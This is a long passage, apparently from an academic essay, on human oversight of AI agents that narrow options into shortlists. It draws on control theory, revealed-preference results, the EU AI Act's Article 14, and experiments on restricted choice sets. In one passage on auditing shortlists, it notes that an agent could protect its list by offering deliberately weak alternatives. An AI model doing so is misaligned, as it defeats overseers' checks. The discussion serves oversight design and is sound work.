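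Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Tracking therefore depends on how the system would behave if things were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A rescue agent could make the same kind of mistake if the service had only ever sent boats out in storms and the agent learned from those launches that boats do badly. Its lists would look sensible until the first calm day when a boat was the best plan.

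A person can try to make an agent track her reasons by telling it what she wants or by showing it what she has chosen. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two in an experiment on individual choices. An AI agent given people's past choices predicted their later ones better than an agent given their stated preferences, and about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk. But an agent given no information about the person still matched 65% of choices. So a traveller whose agent's lists match her choices two times out of three has no evidence that it is tracking her at all. An agent can also predict choices without tracking the reasons for them, because a habit predicts the next choice quite well until the reason for the habit disappears.

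The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justly hold her to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which this condition fails although nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the machine. A list of plans can fail this condition in the same way. Suppose the designer knows that the agent's search misses plans involving two agencies, and trusts the officer to notice. The officer assumes that the search was complete. If a plan that would have saved everyone needed both the coastguard and the fire service, no one would be in a position to know that it was missing.

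Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a philosophical example to show how responsibility can lie with whoever sets the options. A captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says all the prisoners will die if he refuses. Jim chooses, but the threat comes from the captain, whom they call the "choice architect". When software writes the list, the people who built it or decided to use it are in the captain's position. They also say that users have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check feasible.

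These conditions don't always favour leaving the final choice to a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome from a distance, without acting at the last moment, so an agent could satisfy both conditions without consulting anyone at the time of the decision. They also don't specify whose reasons count. An agent that follows a hospital's policy against the wishes of the doctor using it may be under meaningful human control, but not under the doctor's. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a crude weapon is fully in control of the attack and fully to blame for it.

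### Errors of exclusion, description and selection

When the officer ends up with a plan that is worse for the principal than another available plan, the mistake may have happened at any of several stages.

An error of exclusion keeps the better plan off the list. The agent's search may never have generated it, the decision rule may have wrongly rejected it, or the plan may have been permissible but the agent dropped it when cutting the list to three. An error of description leaves the plan on the list but misrepresents it. The agent might give B a 30% chance of success when the evidence supports 50%, or might omit that A needs a road that is flooded. The overseer makes an error of selection when the list contains the better plan, accurately described, and she picks another.

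On one evening, for example, the best permissible plan is worth 0.97 to the principal, and the best plan on the shortlist is worth 0.80. A forecast error makes another plan, really worth 0.70, look best. The officer, near the end of her shift, takes the plan at the top of the page, which is worth 0.65. The total loss is 0.32, of which 0.17 comes from exclusion, 0.10 from description and 0.05 from selection. The selection loss can also be negative. An officer who knew that the forecast for that valley was always wrong might have ignored it and taken the plan worth 0.80, for a selection loss of −0.10.

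This accounting shows how much of a loss the officer should answer for, but it is hard to do. The service learns how the launched plan went but almost never how the others would have gone, so it may never discover that the machine left a better plan off the list. Investigators who examine only the officer's choice will find her mistakes but miss those made by the machine's designer.

Even selection may not be entirely her own doing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who may treat a recommendation as a default, which changes what she prefers as well as what she knows. An officer who would choose B from a bare list might choose A once the agent has recommended it, without learning anything new about either. The paper proposes altering or withholding recommendations when they would do more harm than good. Withholding suits an agent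 that is supposed to leave the choice open. Altering recommendations strategically might improve the officer's decisions, but the agent's advice would no longer match what it computed, so she could no longer use it to check the agent.

### Misreading the request or wanting something else

A filter can leave out the right plan because it misunderstood the request or because it ranks plans differently from the person it works for. Better instructions would fix only the first fault. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, work out when a record of an adviser's recommendations can show which fault the adviser has.

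Kops and Tsakas consider an adviser that is given a set of options, called a menu, and recommends one. It has a strict ranking of everything it might recommend, but it may misread the menu by overlooking options or considering ones that aren't there, and nobody can observe how it reads it. For example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The adviser understands "economics literature" more broadly than she does and recommends an article from a political science review. Kops and Tsakas assume only that the misreadings are monotonic, meaning that if one menu is part of another, the adviser's reading of the smaller menu is part of its reading of the larger one.

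Suppose a traveller asks the adviser to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, and it recommends Barcelona. She then adds a walking tour to the menu, and it recommends Lisbon. Ordinary consistency rules this out, because both cities were available each time. A misreading can explain the switch if the adviser overlooked Lisbon on the shorter menu. It must have considered Barcelona on that menu to recommend it, so by monotonicity it also considered Barcelona on the longer menu, where it recommended Lisbon. It therefore ranks Lisbon above Barcelona, the opposite of what its first answer suggested.

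Kops and Tsakas prove that a record reveals the adviser's ranking only through pairs of menus like these and chains of such pairs. They also prove that a ranking plus monotonic misreading can explain a record exactly when the chains never form a cycle. If another pair of menus showed in the same way that the adviser ranked Barcelona above Lisbon, no ranking would fit the record, even with monotonic misreading, so the adviser's choosing would be at fault as well as its reading.

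But a record that passes this test may still leave much of the adviser's ranking undetermined. If the adviser never recommends the walking tour, even when the tour is the only option, we can't tell whether it ranks the tour first or last. All its recommendations could therefore agree with the traveller's preferences even if its ranking did not.

Two stronger assumptions have quite different effects:

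1. Suppose the adviser's reading is also right about which menus contain which others, so that one menu is part of another whenever the adviser reads it that way. Kops and Tsakas call this double monotonicity. The only misreading it allows is a consistent swap of names, and the record then reveals both the swap and the ranking. The recommendations can still be absurd. An adviser that reads Lisbon as Barcelona, Barcelona as the walking tour and the walking tour as Lisbon, and that ranks Lisbon first, will recommend Lisbon to someone choosing between Barcelona and the walking tour.
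2. Suppose instead that the adviser only ever recommends something on the menu. This sounds reassuring, but on its own it reveals nothing about the ranking. An adviser that considered just one option from each menu would recommend that option whatever its ranking was.

The second result is a warning about shortlists. If the filter in front of the adviser is narrow enough, a sensible-looking recommendation from the right menu is compatible with any preferences at all. But if the adviser both stays on the menu and has monotonic readings, it must read every menu correctly, and its recommendations obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. This means that once it has recommended one option when a second was available, it never recommends the second when the first is available. The traveller can then learn the adviser's whole ranking from its choices between pairs, which takes 780 questions for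 forty options. Checking that the axiom holds throughout is much harder, because forty options make more than a trillion menus.

These theorems concern an adviser that ranks every option strictly and recommends one. An agent with a permissive rule has no such ranking. If it chose by coin toss, it could recommend Lisbon from one menu and Barcelona from the next without misreading anything. Kops and Tsakas leave partly random advisers to future work.

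Permissive rules can still be checked in a similar way. Under dominance, adding plans to the menu can exclude more plans but can't readmit an excluded one, because whatever dominated it is still there. The same is true of a Pareto front, and of a rule that permits any plan within a margin of the best score, since a new plan can raise the cutoff but not lower it. So if the agent excludes a plan from a short menu and permits it on a longer one that includes all the same plans, it has either misread a menu or isn't following the rule its designers described. The check applies only to the full permissible set, because a shortlist can change for legitimate reasons, such as an effort to show plans that differ from one another.

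### Refusing, asking and checking

If control means that the outcome would follow the overseer's reasons, the design can restore some of it by letting her refuse every plan on the list, ask for plans that the agent left out, and see why it left them out.

Refusing is a strong power if the agent then searches again, but if it means that nobody launches anything, it is worth only as much as doing nothing. A traveller who dislikes all three trips can happily stay at home. Jim and the rescue officer could refuse too, but the consequences would be terrible.

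Asking for excluded plans is more powerful, even when the overseer doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose she can have three plans drawn at random from the 37 that the shortlist omitted. In the table, each plan's value is again a random number between 0 and 1, and doing nothing is worth 0.3.

| Shortlist | She can only pick | She can also refuse and do nothing | She can also see three omitted plans |
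|---|---|---|---|
| The three best | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Three at random | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| The three worst | 0.073 | 0.300 | 0.768 |

The draw also tests the filter. If the shortlist holds the three best plans, no omitted plan will beat them. If the agent chose the shortlist at random, the best extra plan will beat the best original one half the time. If it chose the worst plans, the extra ones will win every time. After twenty or thirty lists, an officer would have a fair idea of which kind of filter she had. A separate program should make the draw, because an agent could protect its shortlist by offering weak alternatives. The test doesn't catch errors in the descriptions, since the agent writes up the extra plans too. To find those, somebody has to compare a few descriptions with the original forecasts and maps.

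Reasons for exclusion are useful only if the officer can check them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. In one of their cases, hard information gives even an uninformed principal some real power. She knows that one of the possible projects would lose her money, but not which one. She can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the losing project, and then accept whatever he proposes. The officer can do the same if the agent's rule produces reasons she can verify. Dominance does, at least once she accepts the probabilities. If the agent writes that A dominates C, anyone can confirm it from the table of chances. "The plan scored below the threshold" is soft information, because she can't see where the score came from.

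The officer may be able to see an excluded plan without being allowed to choose it. If she could restore any plan, the rule would only be advice and would no longer protect the principal who wrote it. But if she could restore none, she couldn't correct a mistake she discovered. The principal can decide beforehand which grounds for exclusion she may override. An unlawful plan might stay excluded whatever the officer thinks, while she could restore one that fell just below a margin or that the agent left off to save space.

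### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already contains a list of what an overseer should be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight, as it stands after the amendments of July 2026. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, among them software that filters job applications and software that dispatches emergency services. Providers must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

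- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth item lets the officer refuse every plan on the list and also reverse a decision. Reversal is less useful than it sounds once the decision is being carried out. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can cancel a project after it has started but loses something by doing so. She cancels only when letting the project continue would be worse for her, and she accepts smaller mistakes. A rescue helicopter can turn round, but the time already spent flying is lost. The warning about automation bias addresses errors in selection.

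Article 14 doesn't mention options that the system left out. An employer whose software passes on three of forty applicants can reject all three and still have no express right to look at the other 37 or to learn what ruled them out. One could argue that the right is implicit, since nobody can monitor a filter for anomalies by looking only at what comes through, but this would have to be argued case by case. The article's one specific procedure has the same gap. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, but no such check is required when the system fails to recognise someone.

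None of this binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need to comply were running late. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14, for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The people drafting the standards therefore still have time to specify whether overseeing a filter includes looking at what it filtered out.

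## Experiments in which people choose from a machine's narrowed list

Researchers have measured how well people do when a system rules out some of their options and makes them choose among the rest. The tasks have a score or a correct answer, so researchers can count mistakes. The experiment closest to an agent with a permissive rule uses a firefighting game in which software narrows the player's options on every turn.

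### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people online, who played 16,000 games. Each game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid of forest tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire can spread. A healthy tile has between one and nine trees, and each burning neighbour has a 10% chance per tree of setting it alight. A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours therefore catches fire with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Fires that the player doesn't put out die after three turns. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

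The researchers first trained a neural network on 150,000 simulated games that it played without people. For each burning tile, the network estimates how well the rest of the game will go if the player puts out that tile now and plays as well as possible afterwards. On every turn, the system uses these estimates to draw up the player's list:

1. It scores every burning tile with the network.
2. It rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
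3. It draws a small random number, W, which averages about 0.008, and adds it to every score except the highest.
4. It keeps the best tile and every other tile that now scores at least 1 − ε.
5. It fades the remaining tiles on the screen, and the player has to pick one that it has not faded.

The parameter ε (epsilon) lies between 0 and 1 and works like the margin in a tolerance rule. The table shows its effect on four burning tiles. The scores are invented, and they are negative because the network predicts losses.

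| Burning tile | Network's score | Rescaled score | On the list at ε = 0 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.25 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −20 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| East | −20.5 | 0.95 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| South | −22 | 0.8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| West | −30 | 0 | no | no | no | yes |

At ε = 0 the player has almost no choice, and at ε = 1 she plays unaided. In between, the list is short when one tile scores well above the rest and long when the network scores many tiles about the same, meaning it estimates that the choice among them makes little difference.

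Because of rescaling, lowering one option's score can add another option to the list. If the west tile scored −60 instead of −30, the south tile's rescaled score would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, and it would join the list at ε = 0.1 even though its own raw score hadn't changed. This doesn't happen with an ordinary margin, so anyone auditing such a system by comparing short and long menus would need to allow for this effect.

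The random number W helps the researchers find the best ε. Without it, a tile just below the cutoff would suddenly join the list as ε rose, and results could jump. They prove that with W, the average result changes smoothly as ε changes, so nearby settings give similar results. Their search algorithm tries the middle of each range of settings, drops the ranges that do clearly worse than the best one, halves the others and repeats. For the same number of games, the algorithm came closer to the best setting than a method that spread the games evenly.

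### What the players added

The researchers tried values of ε from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01, and more widely spaced values up to 1. They report that people did better than both the network and unaided players at several settings, the best of which were between 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, people's average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing alone and 2.31% better than the network's.

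These percentages refer to the cumulative reward, which is roughly the score minus 100, so they describe how much less forest burned. If unaided players had lost 50 of the 100 tiles on average, the results would work out as follows:

| Who chose | Tiles lost |
|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0 |
| The network alone | 36.0 |
| People choosing from the network's list | 35.2 |

The network playing alone would therefore achieve more than nine-tenths of the improvement. The remainder came from people who played much worse than the network but improved on its play when they could choose only among tiles it rated almost equally. The network had the full state of the game as its input, so the players probably had no information that the network lacked. They seem to have corrected some of its mistakes between tiles with close scores.

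The rewards of players with the list stochastically dominated those of unaided players and of the network, so the improvement wasn't limited to the average. Straitouri and colleagues published the study in 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

The researchers say their method ensures that a person using the system will do at least as well, on average, as the person or the network alone, because a search over ε can always fall back on 1, which leaves the person unaided, or on 0, which leaves the network nearly in charge. But this holds only for the true best setting, which researchers have to estimate. They seem to have used the same games both to find the best setting and to measure its advantage. Picking the highest of many noisy averages tends to exaggerate the advantage, which could matter for one of 2.31% but hardly for one of nearly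 30%.

The researchers call the game a toy and accept that the results may not carry over to real tasks. Their system uses the same ε on every turn, although some situations may call for more freedom than others, and it handles only separate options, not continuous quantities such as a dose. They also don't know what determines how much people add. They say the design would have to account for safety and fairness, as well as average reward, in high-stakes uses.

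### Treatments with nearly the same score

Earlier work applied set-valued policies to medicine. Tang and colleagues tested their tolerance rule on the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. The software learned which combinations scored well in each four-hour interval.

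With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one permitted treatment. Two statistical methods estimated what would have happened if doctors had nearly always followed the software's recommendations:

| Treatment | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The single best treatment in each state | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Treatments from the permitted set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The treatments that doctors gave scored 73.1. The gap doesn't prove that the software would have saved more patients, because estimates of untried treatment plans from old records are unreliable, as Tang and colleagues say. They were mainly interested in whether the sets made medical sense.

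Many sets contained neighbouring doses of fluid, or similar doses of vasopressor, but some treated very high doses of both as nearly equivalent to giving nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that doing everything and doing nothing led to similar outcomes. Survival rates may not differ between those two options, but a patient or her family might see an enormous difference between them. This is the closest these studies come to a rule that leaves open a choice about values, but no clinician or patient made that choice, because nobody used the sets to treat patients. One of the researchers, a critical care physician, helped to interpret the sets.

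Healthier patients had more permitted treatments on average than sicker ones. This suits a doctor who wants the most guidance when mistakes would do the most harm, but it also gives her the least choice in the gravest cases. In each state, the researchers also normally limited the sets to treatments that doctors had given at least five times in the training records. This restriction makes sense when the data can't show how well rare treatments work, but it can exclude a good treatment because doctors rarely tried it.

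### Lists that usually contain the right answer

Another line of research concerns classification, where someone has to say which category a case belongs to, such as which animal a photo shows. A prediction set is a list of labels that software considers plausible for a case. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed giving experts such a list and requiring them to choose from it, and tested the idea in simulations. The lists come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling how often a list misses the correct answer. It needs software that gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and a batch of cases whose answers are known:

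1. For each known case, subtract the correct label's score from 1. A high result means that the software did badly on that case.
2. Decide how often the list may miss the correct answer, say 10% of the time, and find a cutoff that about 90% of these results do not exceed. With 120 known cases, the cutoff is the 109th smallest result.
3. For a new case, list every label whose score, subtracted from 1, does not exceed the cutoff.

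With a cutoff of 0.85, the list includes every label that scores at least 0.15. If a blurred photo scores 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for cat, 0.16 for bear and under 0.15 for everything else, the person chooses between those three. About nine lists in ten will contain the correct label, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Aiming for fewer misses makes the lists longer and harder to choose from.

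*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes an experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photos in 16 categories. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the software's top label was right 84.8% of the time. One version of the system required people to pick from its narrowed list of labels, while the other also let them click "Other" and pick any label. People were more accurate when they had to pick from the list, at every setting where the system performed competitively.

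According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people are held to the list because otherwise good results would depend on their learning when to leave it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer some evidence that people did not judge this well. Among those who could leave the list, finding the right label when the list lacked it was less common than answering wrongly when the list contained it. But this comparison is loose, because some of those wrong answers were probably wrong picks from the list, which would have happened without the "Other" button too.

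These results complicate the case for letting an overseer restore options the agent left out. If she can't tell a bad list from a good one, letting her depart from the agent's list may do more harm than good. But the participants could judge a list only by looking at the photo. An officer who can see why the agent excluded a plan, or can compare the shortlist with a random sample of the omitted plans, has evidence about when to depart from the shortlist. The study doesn't show how people with such evidence would do, or whether experts would do better than people recruited online.

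Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also wanted to find the best list length without testing every length on every person. They assumed that someone who finds the correct label on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contained it, so one answer gives information about many lengths. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it is about what the same person would have done with a different list. On average, though, people were more accurate with shorter lists unless the photos were very easy. The researchers also shuffled the recorded answers to break this pattern. Even when they did this for every photo, one of their search methods found a setting only 3.8% less accurate than the best.

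*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no settled account of how a person can best use a prediction set. Someone who sees the list of dog, cat and bear, and knows that such lists contain the correct label 90% of the time, still doesn't know how likely each of the three is. She therefore has no rule for combining the list with her own impression of the photo. Calibrated probabilities, which match how often each label turns out to be correct, would give her more information. A rescue officer who gets only a list of permitted plans has the same difficulty, and a table of chances like the one for plans A and B would help her more.

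A robot could use the same lists to decide when to ask for help. If a list contained only one possible next step, the robot would carry it out. If it contained several, the robot would ask a person to choose. If the lists contain the right step 90% of the time and the person always recognises it, the robot would go wrong in at most 10% of cases on average. But if half the lists contained a single step and all the lists missing the right step were among those, the robot would be wrong 20% of the time when it acted without asking. A designer who cares most about unsupervised mistakes would have to measure those separately.

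### When the right answer is missing

Requiring people to choose from a list can improve their average accuracy while making some of their answers worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count it as harm when a person who was right on her own would have been wrong using the system.

For example, suppose someone labels 100 photos and gets 76 right. She then chooses from lists, five of which lack the correct label, including two for photos she had labelled correctly without help. The lists also help her correctly label 12 photos she had got wrong. She now gets 86 right, so her accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but the rate of harm is 2% because the lists caused her to get two photos wrong.

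If people who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that contains it, a narrowed list does harm exactly when it omits the right answer and the person would have chosen that answer alone. Researchers can estimate how often this happens before anyone uses the system by collecting people's unaided answers to cases with known answers and counting how often the person was right but the list would have omitted the answer.

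The researchers did this for 145 people's unaided answers to distorted photos, using lists from five classifiers. Every setting that narrowed the options caused some harm. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The same pattern appeared in the answers people gave when choosing from lists in the 2023 experiment.

To keep harm below a chosen limit, the method accepts a setting only if

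(harmful cases + 1) / (known cases + 1) ≤ limit.

With 120 known cases and a limit of 1%, a single harmful case gives 2/121, about 1.7%, which rules out the setting. With 1,000 known cases, up to nine harmful ones are acceptable. With few known cases, the method therefore rejects some settings that are safe.

The estimate depends on the assumption about shorter lists. Under a weaker assumption, which experiments can check, the researchers get only a range for the amount of harm, often a wide one. The simple estimate is the bottom of that range, so the true rate may be higher. They also count every wrong answer as equally bad and control only the average harm, so a system could stay within its limit while concentrating the harm on one group of patients.

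A rescue service could use part of this method to test an agent's lists before relying on them. It could ask officers to choose from the full range of plans for past emergencies, then check how often the agent's list would have left out a good choice. The service would still need to decide what counts as a good choice, which is much harder for rescue plans than for photos.

There is less evidence about professionals. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study in which doctors and nurses who used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one in every eight to ten cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians on a related design, in which the system withholds some predictions instead of shortening a list. The clinicians decided on treatment either alone, with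 all of an AI model's predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or with the potentially harmful predictions mostly removed. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

Withholding predictions reduced the overall damage from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An officer might similarly assume that the agent had considered and rejected an omitted plan when its search had never produced it. The experiment's designers also knew the correct diagnoses when they decided which predictions to hide, an advantage that no real agent has.

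### Choices without a correct answer

In all these studies, the software selects the options using a single score and a cutoff or margin. None uses stochastic dominance or several value functions that must agree. The researchers also set a goal for each task beforehand, such as naming the object in a photo, keeping a patient alive or saving forest. People can therefore improve on the software by spotting its mistakes, and the results support the off-switch game's reason for asking them. They provide no evidence about a traveller who knows everything relevant about Lisbon and Barcelona and still has to decide which matters more to her.

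That reason weakens as the software improves, and in the wildfire game it could disappear. The researchers searched for the ε that gave the highest average reward. If a better network left players with no mistakes to correct, the same search would give ε = 0, and players would lose their choice. That would be reasonable in a game where everyone wants to save as many tiles as possible, but a mistake in a rescue where the permitted plans reflect different attitudes to risk.

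Every player had the same reasons, so the experiments also don't show whether the outcome would change with a person's reasons. Suppose a player cares most about a village beside the west tile. The network doesn't take the village into account and gives that tile the lowest score, so at ε = 0.1 the system stops her from putting out the fire that worries her most. She might still get an excellent score in the game, but by her own standard she would have been better off choosing from the whole map.

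Researchers could test this by asking some players to protect one corner of the forest and others to save as many tiles as possible, without retraining the network, and comparing how well each group met its goal with and without the list. If the list helped only the players whose goal matched the one the network was trained for, it would be steering the others. Researchers could also give players two goals, such as saving trees and saving homes, with no set rule for weighing one against the other. Accuracy would then be undefined, so they would have to measure something else, such as whether players with different priorities ended up with different forests, or whether players still stood by their choices after seeing the plans the system had hidden.

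## When the permissible set is large

In the photo experiments, people chose from 16 labels at most, and the rescue officer has so far had only plans A and B. Software that writes its own plans can produce thousands by varying the route, the crew and the departure time. If its decision rule permits hundreds, the officer can't read them all, and somebody has to decide which ones to show her.

### Why the set grows

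Suppose an agent scores n plans on d criteria and keeps every plan that no other plan beats on all of them. Jon Bentley and colleagues worked out in 1978 how many plans survive on average if the scores are random and independent of one another. Writing M(n, d) for that number, with M(n, 1) = 1 because a single criterion leaves only the top plan,

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

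This follows from ranking the plans by the last criterion. Only the plans ranked above the kth plan can beat it, so it survives if none of them beats it on all the other d − 1 criteria. Among the top k plans, M(k, d − 1) survive that comparison on average, and the kth is as likely as any other to be one of them, so its chance of surviving is M(k, d − 1)/k. With two criteria, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

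| Plans considered | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 5 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 14 | 44 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 29 | 157 | 765 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 49 | 426 | 4,947 |

The size of the permissible set depends more on the number of criteria than on the number of plans. Unless scores tie, adding a criterion cannot remove a plan from the set, because a plan that beat each rival on at least one criterion still does. A designer who adds criteria to make the agent more careful therefore also makes its list longer, and with ten criteria the rule removes almost no plans.

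Real sets can be larger still, because plans compete for the same crews and money, and doing well on one criterion often means doing badly on another. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses random options whose scores can't add up to more than a fixed total. With n options and d criteria, the number of unbeaten options then grows roughly in proportion to n^(1 − 1/d), much faster than in the independent case. For 1,000 plans, that is about 55 with two criteria, 242 with three and 717 with five.

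When criteria mostly agree, as when the fastest plan is usually also the safest and the cheapest, few plans remain permissible. This helps Wang's proposal, because value functions as similar as his will seldom disagree about more than a few of the plans. Stochastic dominance also works like a set of criteria, one for each number of lives, which scores a plan by its chance of saving at least that many. Those scores are closely related, since a plan is at least as likely to save 10 or more people as it is to save 20 or more. But many plans can still remain permissible if they differ in how much risk they take.

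### How background uncertainty closes the choice

The agent has so far counted only the people its own plan saves. Suppose it cares instead about how many people survive the storm across the whole region, including those other crews will reach whichever plan it launches. It doesn't know how many people those crews will reach, and Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty can make one plan dominate another when neither did before.

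Plan A saves 10 people for certain, and Plan B has an even chance of saving 24. For any target for the total number of survivors, B reaches the target and A misses it if B succeeds and the background falls between 10 and 24 short. A reaches the target and B misses it if B fails and the background falls less than 10 short. Because B is equally likely to succeed or fail, it is more likely than A to reach the target if the background is more likely to land in the first range, which is 14 lives wide, than in the second, which is 10 wide. If that holds for every target, B dominates A.

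Whether it holds depends on how quickly the background probabilities change from one number to the next. Tarsney's examples use the Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, ρ, measures how spread out it is, and half the probability lies within about 0.7ρ of the middle. The hardest targets for B are the low ones, because there the range that favours A is closer to the peak. Working through those targets shows that B dominates A exactly when

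e^(10/ρ) + e^(−14/ρ) < 2.

At a scale of 20, the left side is about 2.15, so both plans remain permissible. At 40, it is about 1.99, so B dominates. B begins to dominate at a scale of about 35. The table gives the chance of reaching three targets, measured from the middle of the agent's estimate of the background.

| Target | A, scale 20 | B, scale 20 | A, scale 40 | B, scale 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
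| 100 below | 99.80% | 99.78% | 96.80% | 96.82% |
| At the middle | 69.7% | 67.5% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| 24 above | 24.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% | 38.7% |

At a scale of 40, B's advantage on the lower targets is tiny, but dominance requires only that B never do worse. The agent now has one permissible plan instead of two, though neither plan has changed.

Tarsney proves a general version. Moving from A to B raises the chance of saving at least n lives by 0.5 for each n from 11 to 24, an upside of 7, and lowers it by 0.5 for each n from 1 to 10, a downside of 5, so the ratio of upside to downside is 1.4. B is certain to dominate if that ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the background distribution rises or falls over a stretch of 24 lives, the gap between the best and worst results. For a Laplace distribution, the factor is e^(24/ρ), so a scale above 71 is enough. This condition is sufficient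 but not necessary, which is why B starts to dominate at a smaller scale. As the scale grows, the factor approaches 1, so any plan with a higher expectation will eventually dominate one with a lower expectation.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently proves that for any two lotteries with different averages, some background noise makes the one with the higher average dominant. With enough background uncertainty of the right shape, the permissible set therefore shrinks towards the plans that an agent maximising expected lives would pick.

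### Small chances of huge payoffs

The effect is weaker when a plan's high expectation comes from a small chance of an enormous success. At a scale of 40, a plan that either succeeds or saves nobody can't dominate A if its chance of success is below about 22%, even if success would save a million people. Tarsney's rule of thumb is that a long shot can't dominate a certain gain if its probability is much below the certain gain divided by the width of the range that holds the middle half of the background probability.

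When the background uncertainty is narrow, this protects cautious choices. But Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about total value should be unsure of that total by the equivalent of at least a billion lives. For a gain of ten certain lives, the threshold then falls to around one in a hundred million. If another plan offered a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 million people, the agent would have to rule out A, because that plan would save 20 people in expectation and its probability is above the threshold. Many officers would refuse to give up ten certain rescues for that chance.

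Tarsney accepts this. He thinks the arguments for avoiding dominated options are far stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots, so if a long shot turns out to be dominant, the case for taking it was better than we thought. This is a strong reply for someone who agrees that only the total matters. But an officer may also care about the difference she makes, and she may dread coming back with nobody, however many people survive elsewhere. If that attitude is reasonable, the agent shouldn't add the background to her choice.

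*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) describes a similar conflict over money. People commonly turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. The paper shows that, with a plausible amount of background risk, nobody can turn down such bets while also avoiding dominated options and taking the background risk into account. An agent that avoids dominated options and accounts for background risk will therefore exclude choices that people often make. It is correcting their mistakes if they were wrong to ignore background risk, and otherwise it is overriding their preferences.

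### Setting the background distribution

Whoever sets the agent's background distribution therefore decides whether the officer gets a choice. A designer can remove the choice between A and B by raising the scale from 20 to 40. The officer will then see only one plan and might reasonably conclude that the facts left no alternative.

The shape of the distribution matters as much as its width. Tarsney's result needs a background whose tails shrink no faster than exponentially. The tails of a normal distribution (a bell curve) shrink faster, and with a normal background A stays permissible however wide the curve is. With a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, A has the advantage only for targets about 28 standard deviations below the middle, where the probability has more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. A designer could not learn from any data what the distribution looks like there, but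 under dominance as Tarsney defines it, whether the officer has a choice depends on that region.

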